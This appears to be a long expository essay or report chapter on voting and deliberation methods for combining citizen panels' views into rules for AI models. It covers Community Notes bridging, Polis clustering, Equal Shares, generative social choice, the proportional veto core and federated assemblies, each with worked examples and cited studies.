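Community Notes at first decided by majority which notes were helpful. In March 2022 it switched to a bridging algorithm, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, document. Users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

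μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u measures how generously user u rates. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on an axis of disagreement, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for generosity and viewpoint. The algorithm fits all these numbers together to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. X shows a note only if i_n is above 0.40 and the note passes further checks, including one that it isn't too one-sided.

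Once the users' numbers are fixed, scoring a note means drawing the best-fitting straight line through its ratings, with users' positions on the horizontal axis (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, *Gaming Consensus*, 2026). The slope is f_n, and the height at position zero determines i_n.

Suppose there are two camps of equally generous users, at positions 1 and −1, and μ is 0.17. If a note averages 0.9 in the first camp and 0.1 in the second, its fitted rating at position zero is 0.5. Without the penalties, i_n is 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33, so the note stays hidden, even if nine tenths of the ratings come from the first camp and the average rating is 0.82. A note that averages 0.6 in both camps has an i_n of 0.43 and appears. Unlike a simple average, the model can therefore discount a one-sided turnout.

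Whether M passes depends on where the fit puts zero. Suppose the model places panel 5 on one side and everybody else on the other. Halfway between them, estimated support for M is 57.5%, which would pass a threshold of half. But the model penalizes positions far from zero, so the fit will tend to put zero near the average participant, where estimated support is 35%. A small community therefore may not get the same weight as everybody else combined.

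### Who counts as a group

Whoever chooses the groups can give almost any statement a low score. If organizers grouped people by a trait that separated Q's supporters from everyone else, Q's max-min score would fall from 0.70 to zero. Organizers can also weaken the protection against R by grouping people by something irrelevant, such as month of birth. Each group would then support R at about the overall rate, so R's score would rise from 0.05 to roughly 0.33.

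The second case matters for panels drawn by lottery from one population. Such panels differ mostly by chance, so bridging across them adds little to a count of all participants. Panels can serve as the groups for bridging when they represent communities that may really disagree. Organizers can then set the groups before anyone votes, and everyone can see who belongs to which.

Grouping participants by demographic traits, such as age or religion, can reveal divisions within a panel. But Konya and colleagues warn that with many subgroups, one low and possibly wrong estimate of a subgroup's support can exclude a statement that bridges the main divide. Hafid and colleagues add that the method needs sensitive personal data and depends on the quality of that data.

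Computing opinion groups from votes avoids the need to ask for personal data, but the groups are less certain than they look on a map. The Computational Democracy Project itself says there is no single right way to find them. Polis continually updates its groups from the previous ones and doesn't save the steps, so Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got the same number in only 70 of 112 conversations, and usually a higher one in the rest. The software also can't put all participants in a single group, because the minimum is two.

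A small community may not get its own cluster. Polis reported just two groups in about three quarters of the conversations. Its map shows the largest differences across all statements, so people who disagree with the majority only about sacred knowledge will probably end up in a larger group and lose even the power to block.

### Missing votes

Bridging needs votes from every group on every statement, and online platforms rarely have them. Gelauff found that the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements in the Polis conversations where participants could keep adding more. The median was 93% where the list was short enough to finish.

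Missing votes can raise or lower a statement's score, depending on the formula. When a group has no votes on a statement, Polis estimates the group's agreement as (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half. If panels 1 to 4 never saw M, its score would be about 0.059 instead of 0.0017, and a local demand would look like a fairly good bridge only because no other panel had considered it. Organizers should require a minimum number of votes from each group before they publish a score.

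Community Notes makes the opposite assumption. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that its penalty on i_n works like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note has k ratings and r is their average after subtracting the effects of generosity and viewpoint, it passes only if

r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k).

With 100 ratings, r has to be about 0.44, but with ten it has to be 0.76. The higher threshold stops a few enthusiasts from publishing a note, but it also holds back notes that few people see. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 waiting notes that met the core model's other conditions and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. X publishes only about 9% of all notes.

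Small language communities are at a disadvantage under such a rule. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that Greek notes received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek rate to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters explained the gap. Hindi notes remained somewhat below the global rate even after the adjustment.

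The order in which people see statements can also hurt a minority. Polis is designed to show popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone opposed. (A bug switched this off between March 2025 and July 2026.) If the first ten people to see M were from panels 1 to 4, it might rarely reach members of panel 5.

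Panels can avoid most of these problems because their members can vote on every statement in a short list. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm withheld 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note. It withheld 30 to 40% with the sparse ratings typical of X, even though all the raters were honest and unpolarized. The simulations also differed in other settings, so missing ratings may not explain the whole gap.

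### A second kind of disagreement

Community Notes places everyone on one axis, which mostly corresponds to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that two axes described them better than one. The second axis reduced the error in predicting held-out ratings by 6%, while a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

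The second axis could have reflected only the topics of the notes. To check, they estimated users' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same users rated notes on those topics. The second axis still improved the predictions considerably, so it captures something about the raters. It may not be exactly the trust axis, because it corresponded only weakly to the one in the main fit.

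Some notes hardly divide left from right but do divide people on the second axis. Andreou and Sirivianos took the least politically divisive notes with at least 100 ratings and sorted them by how much they divided raters on the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the least divisive fifth and 11.7% of the most divisive fifth. Adding an axis would not by itself get the most divisive notes published, because their i_n is low in both versions of the model, and some of them may really be less helpful. But a model with one axis doesn't record that people at one end of the second axis support them.

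M could easily be such a case. If panel 5's members are spread evenly between left and right, a model with only a political axis will estimate about 35% support for M across that axis. M will look like an unpopular rule that divides nobody, even though one community almost unanimously wants it. Adding axes may not fix this, since Selvam and colleagues warn that extra axes may capture differences in tone or humor instead of viewpoint. Organizers who know which panel each ballot came from can report support by panel instead.

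### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues used bridging with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations. More than 100 peacebuilders took part. The team defined three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Palestinian citizens of Israel may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians, so they might have been marginalized if the team had used only those two groups. As a separate group, they could prevent a statement from counting as common ground.

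Each group first held its own dialogue, and then all three held a joint one. Israeli Jews went first because of the unequal power between the sides. In the separate dialogues, the team asked participants about their values, hopes for the future and "red lines", meaning acts they would not commit or would not accept from the other side. Some answers matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The team shared such results with all sides to build trust before the joint dialogue.

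Every dialogue followed the same four steps:

1. Participants answered questions anonymously in their own words and voted on a sample of other people's answers. A statistical model estimated the missing votes.
2. The team selected answers that did well on max-min agreement or on the Community Notes model. Using both reduced the risk that one poor estimate would exclude a good statement.
3. A language model condensed the selected answers into a few statements, which language experts and representatives of the sides reviewed.
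4. All participants voted on every final statement, without any estimated votes.

About 120 people joined the final dialogue. It produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first, with support no lower than 92% in any group. Another five statements addressed people in the region. Recognition of both peoples' right to self-determination had at least 96% support in every group, and a demand to end the occupation and settlement expansion had at least 84%.

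The dialogues show that bridging can find specific common ground in a bitter conflict, at least among people who already work for peace. The participants were volunteers and did not represent the two populations, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the algorithms contributed. The joint statements came from a new vote by individuals. The separate dialogues prepared for that vote, but no formula combined their conclusions.

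It is harder to tell what happened to concerns that only one group held. To avoid inflaming the conflict, the team didn't publish figures for each side, so outsiders can't see which statements one group strongly supported and another rejected. Konya and colleagues also warn that bridging may favor bland statements because they are easier to agree on. However, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no stable link between ambiguity and broader support in four Polis datasets.

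The team took several precautions against bias. Representatives of the sides jointly reviewed the questions, draft statements and final results. The team ranked the statements by averaging the groups' results with equal weight, so a side couldn't gain influence by bringing more people. The final vote was also a check on the language model, since participants could reject a statement that misrepresented them.

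### Faking agreement and blocking it

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple count, because extra votes from one side have little effect. But when an algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their votes, coordinated users can appear to disagree with one another and then all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested this on past data from X, not on the live system. They found that coordinated users could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. The figure was 7.0% under narrower assumptions about which viewpoints users could imitate. Among all notes below the threshold, the share was 27 to 32%, because many were just under it and were easier targets.

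These figures apply to the core model without X's other defenses, which check for suspicious patterns of joint rating and require support from both sides. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes. X has since added another defense that recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors, and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the original. This greatly reduces the influence of a group that chooses which notes to rate.

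Hostile raters can also suppress notes. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, a minority voted down helpful notes of one political leaning. Between 5 and 19% of raters were enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarized the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. At about 20%, all the targeted notes were hidden, while other notes were hardly affected. X's filter for unreliable raters stopped working because it compares each rater with the consensus, which the hostile raters had shifted. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's own assumptions, so the exact percentages may not apply to real people.

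Organizers who use panels can almost entirely prevent people from faking viewpoints. If they verify members and treat each panel as a group, nobody can join a panel by voting like its members. If they compute clusters from the ballots instead, members can still vote insincerely to be placed in another cluster, although each has only one ballot. X's new defense resembles sortition, since both rely on invited participants rather than whoever turns up. X's tools for detecting coordination would be less useful for panels, because members vote once and leave no long record.

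Blocking carries over fully, and max-min agreement makes it easier. With a threshold of half, 21 members of one panel could defeat Q by withdrawing their support, whereas 101 people would have to withdraw theirs if all participants were counted together. Getting M adopted would take at least 120 new supporters, 30 in each of panels 1 to 4. Verifying participants doesn't prevent blocking, because the 21 are real members with a right to vote. Organizers can't easily tell sabotage from a sincere objection, but they can ask a panel that blocks a rule for its reasons and publish them.

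Organizers have even more power. In the open-ended Polis conversations, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, and Polis didn't notify the people who wrote them. An organizer who rejects M removes it before any formula applies. Polis also favors easy access over checking identity, so it may count one person as several.

Max-min agreement gives every admitted panel a veto. Ten activists who registered as a community assembly could block any rule that the other 500 participants supported. Organizers should therefore decide which panels count as groups before anyone votes.

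## Proportional slates and minority vetoes

Bridging can keep rule R (never state a political view) out of a specification, but it can't get rule M (protect sacred knowledge) in. Proportional methods instead give each group influence in proportion to its size. Some choose a slate, or set of statements, and give every large enough group a share of the places. Others choose a single statement and let every group strike out a share of the options. Tests so far have involved real or simulated individuals within one process, not separate panels.

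### Justified representation

Suppose a specification has room for five new statements and the 500 panel participants have voted on a long list, on which Q (describe the main positions), M and R have the most supporters. With n participants and k places, n/k people should be able to claim one place, which here means 100 people. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, turned this idea into a condition called justified representation. Whenever at least n/k people support the same statement, the slate must contain a statement that at least one of them supports. The paper also proves that at least one slate meets this condition, however people vote.

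M has 175 supporters, well above the quota. The 95 in panel 5 would fall just short on their own, so M has a claim only because 80 people in panels 1 to 4 also backed it.

The claim is weak, however, because Q can satisfy it. Once Q is in the slate, M's supporters can complain only if at least 100 of them don't support Q. At least 65 members of panel 5 must support both rules, since Q has 70 supporters there and M has 95. If 11 more of M's supporters also support Q, fewer than 100 are left who can complain. Organizers could then fill the other four places with rewordings of Q, and M's supporters would still count as represented.

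Stronger conditions exist for larger groups. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) defines proportional justified representation: if ℓ × n/k people agree on at least ℓ statements, the slate must contain at least ℓ statements that each have a supporter in the group. Extended justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues introduced, requires that at least one member of the group support ℓ statements in the slate. Neither condition guarantees M a place. M's supporters can claim only one place, which Q can fill, and there would need to be 200 of them to claim a second.

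### The Method of Equal Shares

A voting rule can do more for a minority than these conditions require. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced the Method of Equal Shares in 2021 for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. As Flanigan and Volić set it out, the method works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among the participants. If there are five places and each statement costs 1, each of the 500 people holds 0.01.
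2. For each statement, find the lowest price per supporter that would cover its cost. Supporters who have less than this pay whatever they have left.
3. Buy the statement with the lowest price and charge its supporters.
4. Repeat until no remaining statement has supporters who can afford it.

The method buys Q first. Q's 350 supporters pay about 0.0029 each and keep about 0.0071. Even if all of M's supporters helped pay for Q, together they still have 1.25, which is enough to buy M. R's supporters have at least 1.19, so they could afford R too. The method buys M next because it costs 0.0057 per supporter, compared with 0.0060 for R.

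Whether R then gets a place depends on how the ballots overlap. If all of R's supporters also paid for Q, they can still afford R as long as no more than 32 of them paid for M as well. Opponents have no veto under this method, so R could enter the slate with almost no support in panels 4 and 5.

Flanigan and Volić note that the method always satisfies extended justified representation. M gets in because its supporters had spent only part of their money, not because of that guarantee, which Q alone could have met.

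The number of places therefore matters a great deal. With three places instead of five, each person would hold only 0.006, and M's supporters would have too little to secure it a place, however the ballots overlapped. A city's budget has a real limit, but a specification can usually take another rule, so the organizers choose the number more or less freely. They should set it before anyone votes.

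Organizers also have to decide whether individual participants or whole panels hold the money. Suppose they treat each panel as a single voter that supports whatever a majority of its members supported. Each panel holds 1, pays 0.2 for Q and keeps 0.8. Panels 1 to 3 can buy R together, but panel 5 can't buy M alone. The method then selects R over M, because it no longer counts M's supporters outside panel 5. Organizers who want to protect minorities should run the method on individual ballots from all the panels.

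### Results in two cities

The Polish town of Wieliczka first used Equal Shares in April 2023, to divide 1 million zloty among environmental projects. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues report in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) that 6,586 people voted on 64 projects, of which 30 won. They compared the result with what would have happened under the usual rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Under Equal Shares, 18% of voters got none of the projects they had voted for. Under the usual rule, that share would have been 28%, and the southern part of the municipality would have had no projects.

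The team included the method's inventors, but anyone can check the counts against the published calculation. A more serious limitation is that the comparison applies both rules to the same ballots, and people might vote differently if they knew the town used the other rule.

People with a local concern can lose because they also voted for projects that many others wanted. A nature trail cost 100,000 zloty, but its supporters had only 93,900 left after helping to fund more popular projects. Another project fell two zloty short of its cost of 50,000.

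The method often stops with money left over, so organizers rerun it with larger imaginary budgets until the winners use up nearly all the real money. In Wieliczka this raised each voter's share from about 151 to 313 zloty. A slate could be filled similarly by raising everyone's share until all the places are taken, which could add a statement that narrowly missed.

The Swiss city of Aarau used the method two months later. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, about 1,800 voters distributed points among 33 projects, 17 of which shared 50,000 francs. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) reports that the usual rule would have funded only seven projects, but that Equal Shares dropped the third most popular one to make room for smaller ones. Flanigan and Volić add that every district got at least one project, whereas the usual rule would have funded only projects in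 the center or for the whole city.

Both cases suggest that the method spreads benefits more widely but leaves out some popular proposals. They are weaker evidence about rules for AI, because a rule for an assistant applies to everyone who uses it, while a new bench in one district hardly affects people in another.

### Slates that a language model writes

In a city vote, the winners have to come from a fixed list. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, removed this limit by having a language model write the statements. The model also predicts how each person would rate a statement, based on what that person wrote in a survey. Their process builds a slate of k statements in rounds:

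1. The model looks for a statement that some group of n/k people would all rate highly. It tries to make the lowest rating in that group as high as possible.
2. The process adds this statement to the slate and assigns it to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings.
3. It sets those people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

If the model did both jobs perfectly, the slate would satisfy balanced justified representation. "Balanced" means that each statement represents the same number of people, give or take one. The condition rules out any group of at least n/k people who would all rate some other statement θ or higher but all rate their assigned statements below θ.

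The proof starts with any group of that size and the first round in which the process assigns a statement to one of its members. The whole group was still available at the start of that round, so the model could have written the statement they all wanted. If it wrote a different one, everyone assigned in that round, including the group's member, must have rated it at least θ, so the group can't all be below θ.

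This condition protects M better than the original one because it uses ratings instead of yes-or-no votes. Suppose M's supporters think M captures their opinion "perfectly" and Q only "mostly". A slate that assigned all of them to Q would fail the condition, since more than 100 people would agree that M is better.

Fish and colleagues tested the process in November 2023 with a grant from OpenAI. They asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and GPT-4 turned the answers into five statements. Four were mostly about privacy and users' control over their data. The fifth was that chatbots should avoid false or misleading information. A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. When the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, 75 said theirs captured their full opinion "perfectly" and another 18 said "mostly".

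These ratings are high, but the question was not very divisive. Before seeing any results, 49 people in the first sample had already given the top rating to a single example statement about letting users opt out. The two samples had different introductions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, without a rival slate, we can't tell how much the algorithm contributed. With five places and 100 people, the guarantee doesn't cover groups of fewer than 20.

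In the pilot, GPT-4 tended to write bland statements meant to satisfy everybody when it wrote for a large group all at once. It did better with small groups of people who already agreed, and four of the five final statements came from such groups. A community like panel 5 may therefore get a specific rule only if the software first identifies it as a group.

### PROSE and the cost of wrong predictions

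*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) develops the idea into a system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). It needs only a text from each person, such as a comment or review. Organizers limit the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements, and each person controls an equal share of those words. A larger group can therefore get a longer statement or several short ones.

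The researchers ran PROSE with GPT-4o on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, who had used Polis to suggest improvements to their city. They compared it with four alternatives, including asking GPT-4o for a proportional summary. PROSE had the highest average rating on all four datasets, between 3.4 and 3.9 on a six-point scale. But on reviews of an obesity drug, its lead over two of the four alternatives was small enough to be due to chance.

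They also looked for cases in which a large enough group would have preferred another statement. With PROSE, they found such a case for 5 to 19% of the statements they checked, compared with 13 to 68% with the alternatives.

All these ratings came from GPT-4o, with a different prompt from the one PROSE used, and nobody asked the reviewers or the residents for theirs. PROSE did better than the alternatives on one set of model predictions, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the 2023 pilot's ratings from real people.

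The paper's main theoretical result shows how prediction errors weaken the guarantee. It uses four measures of error:

- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- δ is how far people's ratings of a new statement may fall below the level the model aimed for.
- γ is the support that the model's statement gets as a fraction of the best possible support.
- μ reflects the model's tendency to write less than the word limit allows, and equals 1 if it uses the limit fully.

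With perfect answers, a group has a valid complaint if it is large enough and all its members rate some other statement above a threshold and the one they get below it. When the answers contain errors, the guarantee covers only groups that are 1/(γμ) times as large, and only losses of more than 2β + δ rating points. The β counts twice because the model may underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the one it gets. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on 2β + δ in the worst case.

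Suppose all statements are equally long and γ and μ are both 0.8. The quota then rises from 100 people to 157, which M's 175 supporters still meet. If γ and μ are both 0.7, the quota rises to 205 and M loses its protection. In simulations with random errors, the slates did much better than these limits. But β has to cover the worst-predicted person, and models may well predict an unfamiliar community less accurately than everyone else. If the panels can vote on the finished statements, organizers can replace the predictions with real ratings where accuracy matters most.

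### When the statements conflict

A slate can contain statements that contradict each other. Boehmer and colleagues intend this, since they want each statement to represent a different part of the population. The contradictions help readers of a public opinion summary see what people disagree about, but they make the slate harder for a developer to use. If one group wins a place for R and another wins a place for "state a view when a user asks for one", the assistant can't obey both when a user asks for its view.

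If two statements conflict, organizers could mark them as incompatible before the vote and let the method select only one. Under Equal Shares, the losing group would be partly compensated because it could spend its money on other statements. But its members might not care about any other statement, and then the slate could break the proportionality guarantee. Organizers could instead send both statements to the drafters and let them resolve the conflict, perhaps through separate defaults for different communities. The drafters would then decide the most disputed questions, and the proportional vote would only be advisory.

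Many rules don't raise this problem. An assistant can follow M, Q and R together. Proportional slates seem best suited to such rules, where a minority wants something added and the majority doesn't much mind. Where an assistant has to do one thing or another, the panels need a method that picks a single statement and still takes minorities into account.

### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed such a method in 1981, and Chooi and colleagues have adapted it to statements that a language model writes. A group of people can block a statement if they all prefer the same large set of alternatives to it. The smaller the group, the larger that set must be:

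share of options the group prefers > 1 − group's share of participants.

The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no group can block. If the list of statements is finite, the core always contains at least one.

Suppose the panels are choosing among ten wordings of a rule on sacred songs, from "never recite them" to "recite them on request". If the members of each group have the same ranking, they can block this many:

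| Group | Share of participants | Wordings it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Ten activists | 2% | 0 |
| M's supporters in panel 5 | 19% | 1 |
| All of M's supporters | 35% | 3 |
| Everyone else | 65% | 6 |

If M's supporters all want the strictest wording and everyone else wants the most permissive, M's supporters can block the three most permissive wordings and the others can block the six strictest, leaving only the seventh-strictest. A majority vote would have chosen the most permissive wording, so the veto moves the result partway toward the minority's preference.

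Unlike under max-min agreement, a tiny group can't block anything on a short list. But a minority can veto a wording only if there are several to choose from. If the only options are to adopt a rule or not, blocking either one takes more than half of all participants, and the method becomes an ordinary majority vote.

A specification usually needs several rules. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to slates. Groups can partially veto a set of statements, which limits how many of them a slate may include.

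### Finding a statement that nobody can block

A language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so nobody can rank them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure a set of options by how likely the model is to produce one of them. They also add a small allowance, ε, to the share that a group must prefer before it can block anything, because with unlimited options every statement might otherwise be blockable. Their algorithm is simple:

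1. Have the model write a large number of statements.
2. Pick a participant at random and ask which remaining statement they like least.
3. Delete that statement.
4. Repeat until one statement is left.

This works because a group that wants to block the last statement has too few alternatives that all its members prefer. On each turn, a member of the group deleted a statement they liked even less than the last one standing, so they never deleted an alternative the whole group preferred. Each of these turns removed one of the other statements, which limits how many preferred alternatives there can be. The rest of the proof shows that the random samples are close enough to the full population and the model's full range of statements.

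The number of statements and questions needed grows roughly with 1/ε², regardless of how many people take part, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For an allowance ε of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions. A random sample of only 30 statements would contain a good one with the same probability, but it would be hard to recognize.

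No panel member could pick the worst of 10,800 statements. Asking people to compare two at a time would take about 58 million comparisons in total. In practice a model would have to predict most of the answers, or organizers would have to use far fewer statements than the proof requires.

Fewer statements and voters may be enough. Chooi and colleagues had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements. They then tested several voting rules with only 20 statements and 20 of the simulated people. They scored each winner by its critical ε, the smallest allowance at which no group could block it, so zero is best. Winners under a veto rule averaged less than 0.002 on all six topics.

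They also asked GPT models to write a common-ground statement directly. The average scores on abortion show when this goes wrong:

| Method | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model that read 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model that read descriptions of 20 people | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Statement picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The models did well with the mixed population but poorly when everyone was conservative, even when given the group's own statements. A model could also do poorly at writing a rule for a community with unusual views. However, the people in this test were simulated, and simulated conservatives may be more alike than real ones.

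### Schulze voting and duplicate options

Chooi and colleagues object to the Habermas Machine's use of the Schulze method because it can override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority. The veto core protects minorities in every vote, not only on average.

In the simulations, Schulze winners had an average critical ε of 0.0108 on abortion and no more than 0.004 on the other topics. These values are several times worse than the veto rule's, but still close to zero. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did worse than Schulze on abortion, with an average of 0.0865. The case against Schulze therefore depends more on what could happen in a divided group than on its typical results.

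The Schulze method has an advantage when a list contains duplicates. If every voter ranks a set of options next to each other, adding or removing copies doesn't affect which of the other options can win, so a campaign gains nothing by submitting the same proposal many times.

Under the veto core, adding copies of an option can change the result, giving the option's supporters more power without persuading anyone. If someone adds nine rewordings of "recite them on request" to the ten wordings, M's supporters can block at most six of the 19 options, so at least four versions of the wording they like least will survive their veto.

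Chooi and colleagues argue that the number of interchangeable statements a model writes can be useful information. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The insulting summary wins under the Schulze method if a slight majority prefers it, but under the veto core even a small minority of voters can block it, because it is only one of the 100 summaries.

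They also point out that Schulze's protection covers only exact duplicates. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves more generally that if a voting rule follows the majority when there are only two options, a near-duplicate can change its outcome in some elections, however close the resemblance. Different wordings of a rule are nearly always near-duplicates rather than exact ones, since someone will rank another option between them. The theorem doesn't show that such elections are common, so Schulze may still handle near-duplicates well most of the time.

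The better choice depends on who supplies the options. If anyone can submit as many as they like, resistance to duplicates matters more. If organizers draw the options by a fixed method that all the panels have accepted, the veto core's protection for minorities matters more.

Weights offer a compromise. *$k$-Approval Veto* (2025) describes Kizilkaya and Kempe's version of the veto core, in which both voters and options can have unequal weights. Ten copies of an option could then share the weight of one, and panels could be weighted by the populations they represent. Somebody would still have to decide which options are copies. An analyst who treated M and a rule about private letters as duplicates would make the same mistake here as in a written synthesis.

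Equal Shares is vulnerable to duplicates too. If a reworded copy of Q is added to the list and all of M's supporters approve both versions, they pay for both. They then have only 0.75 left and can't afford M. Raising everyone's budget to fill the empty places would get M selected if there were one extra copy, but with many, M's supporters would keep paying for copies and never save enough. Balanced justified representation avoids this when M's supporters rate M above Q, because extra copies of Q don't make up for leaving out M.

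### Voting strategically and controlling the options

Under Equal Shares, people can gain by not voting for popular statements that will win anyway. Flanigan and Volić mention that proportional rules may encourage people to approve only their top priorities. If M's supporters all leave Q off their ballots, they keep their full 1.75 instead of 1.25. Even if all of them like Q, its other 175 supporters can still pay for it. But if more than 250 of Q's 350 supporters do the same, Q loses.

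This would also make Q's pooled support appear to be 35% instead of 70%, misleading anyone who used the same ballots for bridging or a simple count. Panel members meet and talk, so they can coordinate more easily than voters in a city. Organizers could reduce the temptation by asking people separately which statements they support and which they would spend their share on, though some people would adjust both answers.

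The veto algorithm has a similar weakness. Someone who expects others to delete the worst statement can use their own turn to delete a popular compromise that threatens their favorite. Drawing participants at random makes this harder to plan, because nobody knows who will get the next turn.

Fake participants are a bigger danger to proportional rules than to majority voting. If 500 real people all object to a statement, an attacker needs more than 500 fake participants to win a simple majority for it. Under Equal Shares with five places, 125 are enough to get it selected, because they make up a fifth of the 625 participants and the rule lets a minority of that size add a statement to the specification. Organizers who use these methods therefore need to check identities more carefully.

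As with bridging, organizers have the most power because they control the list of options. Flanigan and Volić say that narrowing the proposals before a city vote is very influential but little studied. When a model writes the options, a slanted prompt or instructions hidden in participants' comments could distort them, just as they could distort a written synthesis.

Chooi and colleagues suggest drawing a participant at random and having the model write a statement from that person's point of view. The mix of statements would then roughly match the mix of participants, so with five equal panels, about a fifth of the statements would come from panel 5. An attacker could add duplicates only by adding participants. A model might still describe the community's concerns badly. Asking the selected people to write or approve their own statements would be safer, and is feasible for a few dozen statements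 but not for thousands.

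## Combining by further deliberation: delegates and AI representatives

A formula can only combine the votes and statements it receives. Organizers can instead send the panels' results to a second body that discusses them and may change them. Suppose a delegate from panel 1 objects that rule M (protect sacred knowledge) would stop an assistant from reciting songs that a community has published itself. A delegate from panel 5 might answer that the community minds only recordings made without its consent, and the two could agree on a narrower rule that no panel had voted on. But the second body could also drop M, and outsiders can't check its reasoning the way they can recalculate a score.

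### Delegates from four European panels

The Conference on the Future of Europe combined separate panels in this way, though its subject was EU policy in general. According to EU Reporter, each of its four panels sent 20 members to the plenary. Agence Europe's *Conference on Future of Europe, discussions stumble over prerogatives of plenary session* lists the expected politicians as 108 members of the European Parliament, 108 members of national parliaments and 54 government representatives. The 80 panel delegates therefore made up less than a quarter of these four groups combined.

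The decision rule put the citizens at a further disadvantage. Democracy International's *Letter to Conference Chairs on behalf of 46 Plenary members* quotes the rule as requiring consensus on proposals at least among the Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments. It didn't mention the citizens, so they had no guaranteed veto. If the plenary clearly departed from their position, the final report had to record this, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement on role and composition of plenary assembly of Conference on Europe*.

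The result was better than these rules suggest. Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues (2022), in *Study on the Citizens' Panels*, found that the final proposals used all of the panels' recommendations in some form. That is a weak standard, though, because a promise to respect traditional culture would count as using M. The evaluators also saw staff misunderstand ideas while grouping the panels' contributions, often late at night and from machine translations. In the plenary, long debates about what the EU treaties allow alienated the delegates, and politicians argued their cases more expertly than the delegates did.

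### Federated assemblies

In *Federated Assemblies*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) propose a more systematic way to form the second body. People sign up for one or more basic assemblies, which can represent a place, an issue or an identity. Assemblies can then federate by creating a parent assembly, and parent assemblies can do the same. Every member of a parent must already sit on one of its child assemblies. In the Global Assembly, by contrast, organizers chose the core members separately from the community meetings.

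If every assembly has n seats, the lottery that fills them should meet three conditions:

- **Equal chances:** if N people belong to the assemblies below a parent, each has a chance of n/N of sitting on it.
- **Fair shares on average:** each child assembly can expect at least its proportional share of the parent's seats. Somebody who belongs to three of the child assemblies counts as a third of a person in each.
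- **Fair shares in every draw:** each child assembly actually gets at least its proportional share, rounded down.

What the paper proves depends on how the assemblies connect:

| Structure | Equal chances | Fair shares on average | Fair shares in every draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree, such as city, state and nation, with each person in one basic assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regions that each have several topic assemblies, which people may combine | Yes | Yes | Within one seat |
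| Any structure | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |

The last two rows also require that groups of people with identical memberships aren't too small. For a tree, the algorithm starts at the bottom and fills the basic assemblies by simple lottery. It then rounds each child's share of the parent's seats up or down at random, so that the child's seats match its share on average, and draws that many members from each child assembly.

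Somebody who joins three topic assemblies would get three chances to reach the region's general assembly. The algorithm therefore allows only some members of each topic assembly to move up. When choosing them, it picks people who belong to many topic assemblies less often.

It is still an open question whether every structure has a lottery that meets all three conditions. Halpern and colleagues searched by computer for such a lottery in 6,400 randomly generated structures and found one in 6,385. The other 15 searches, all among the largest structures, didn't finish.

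### When assemblies overlap

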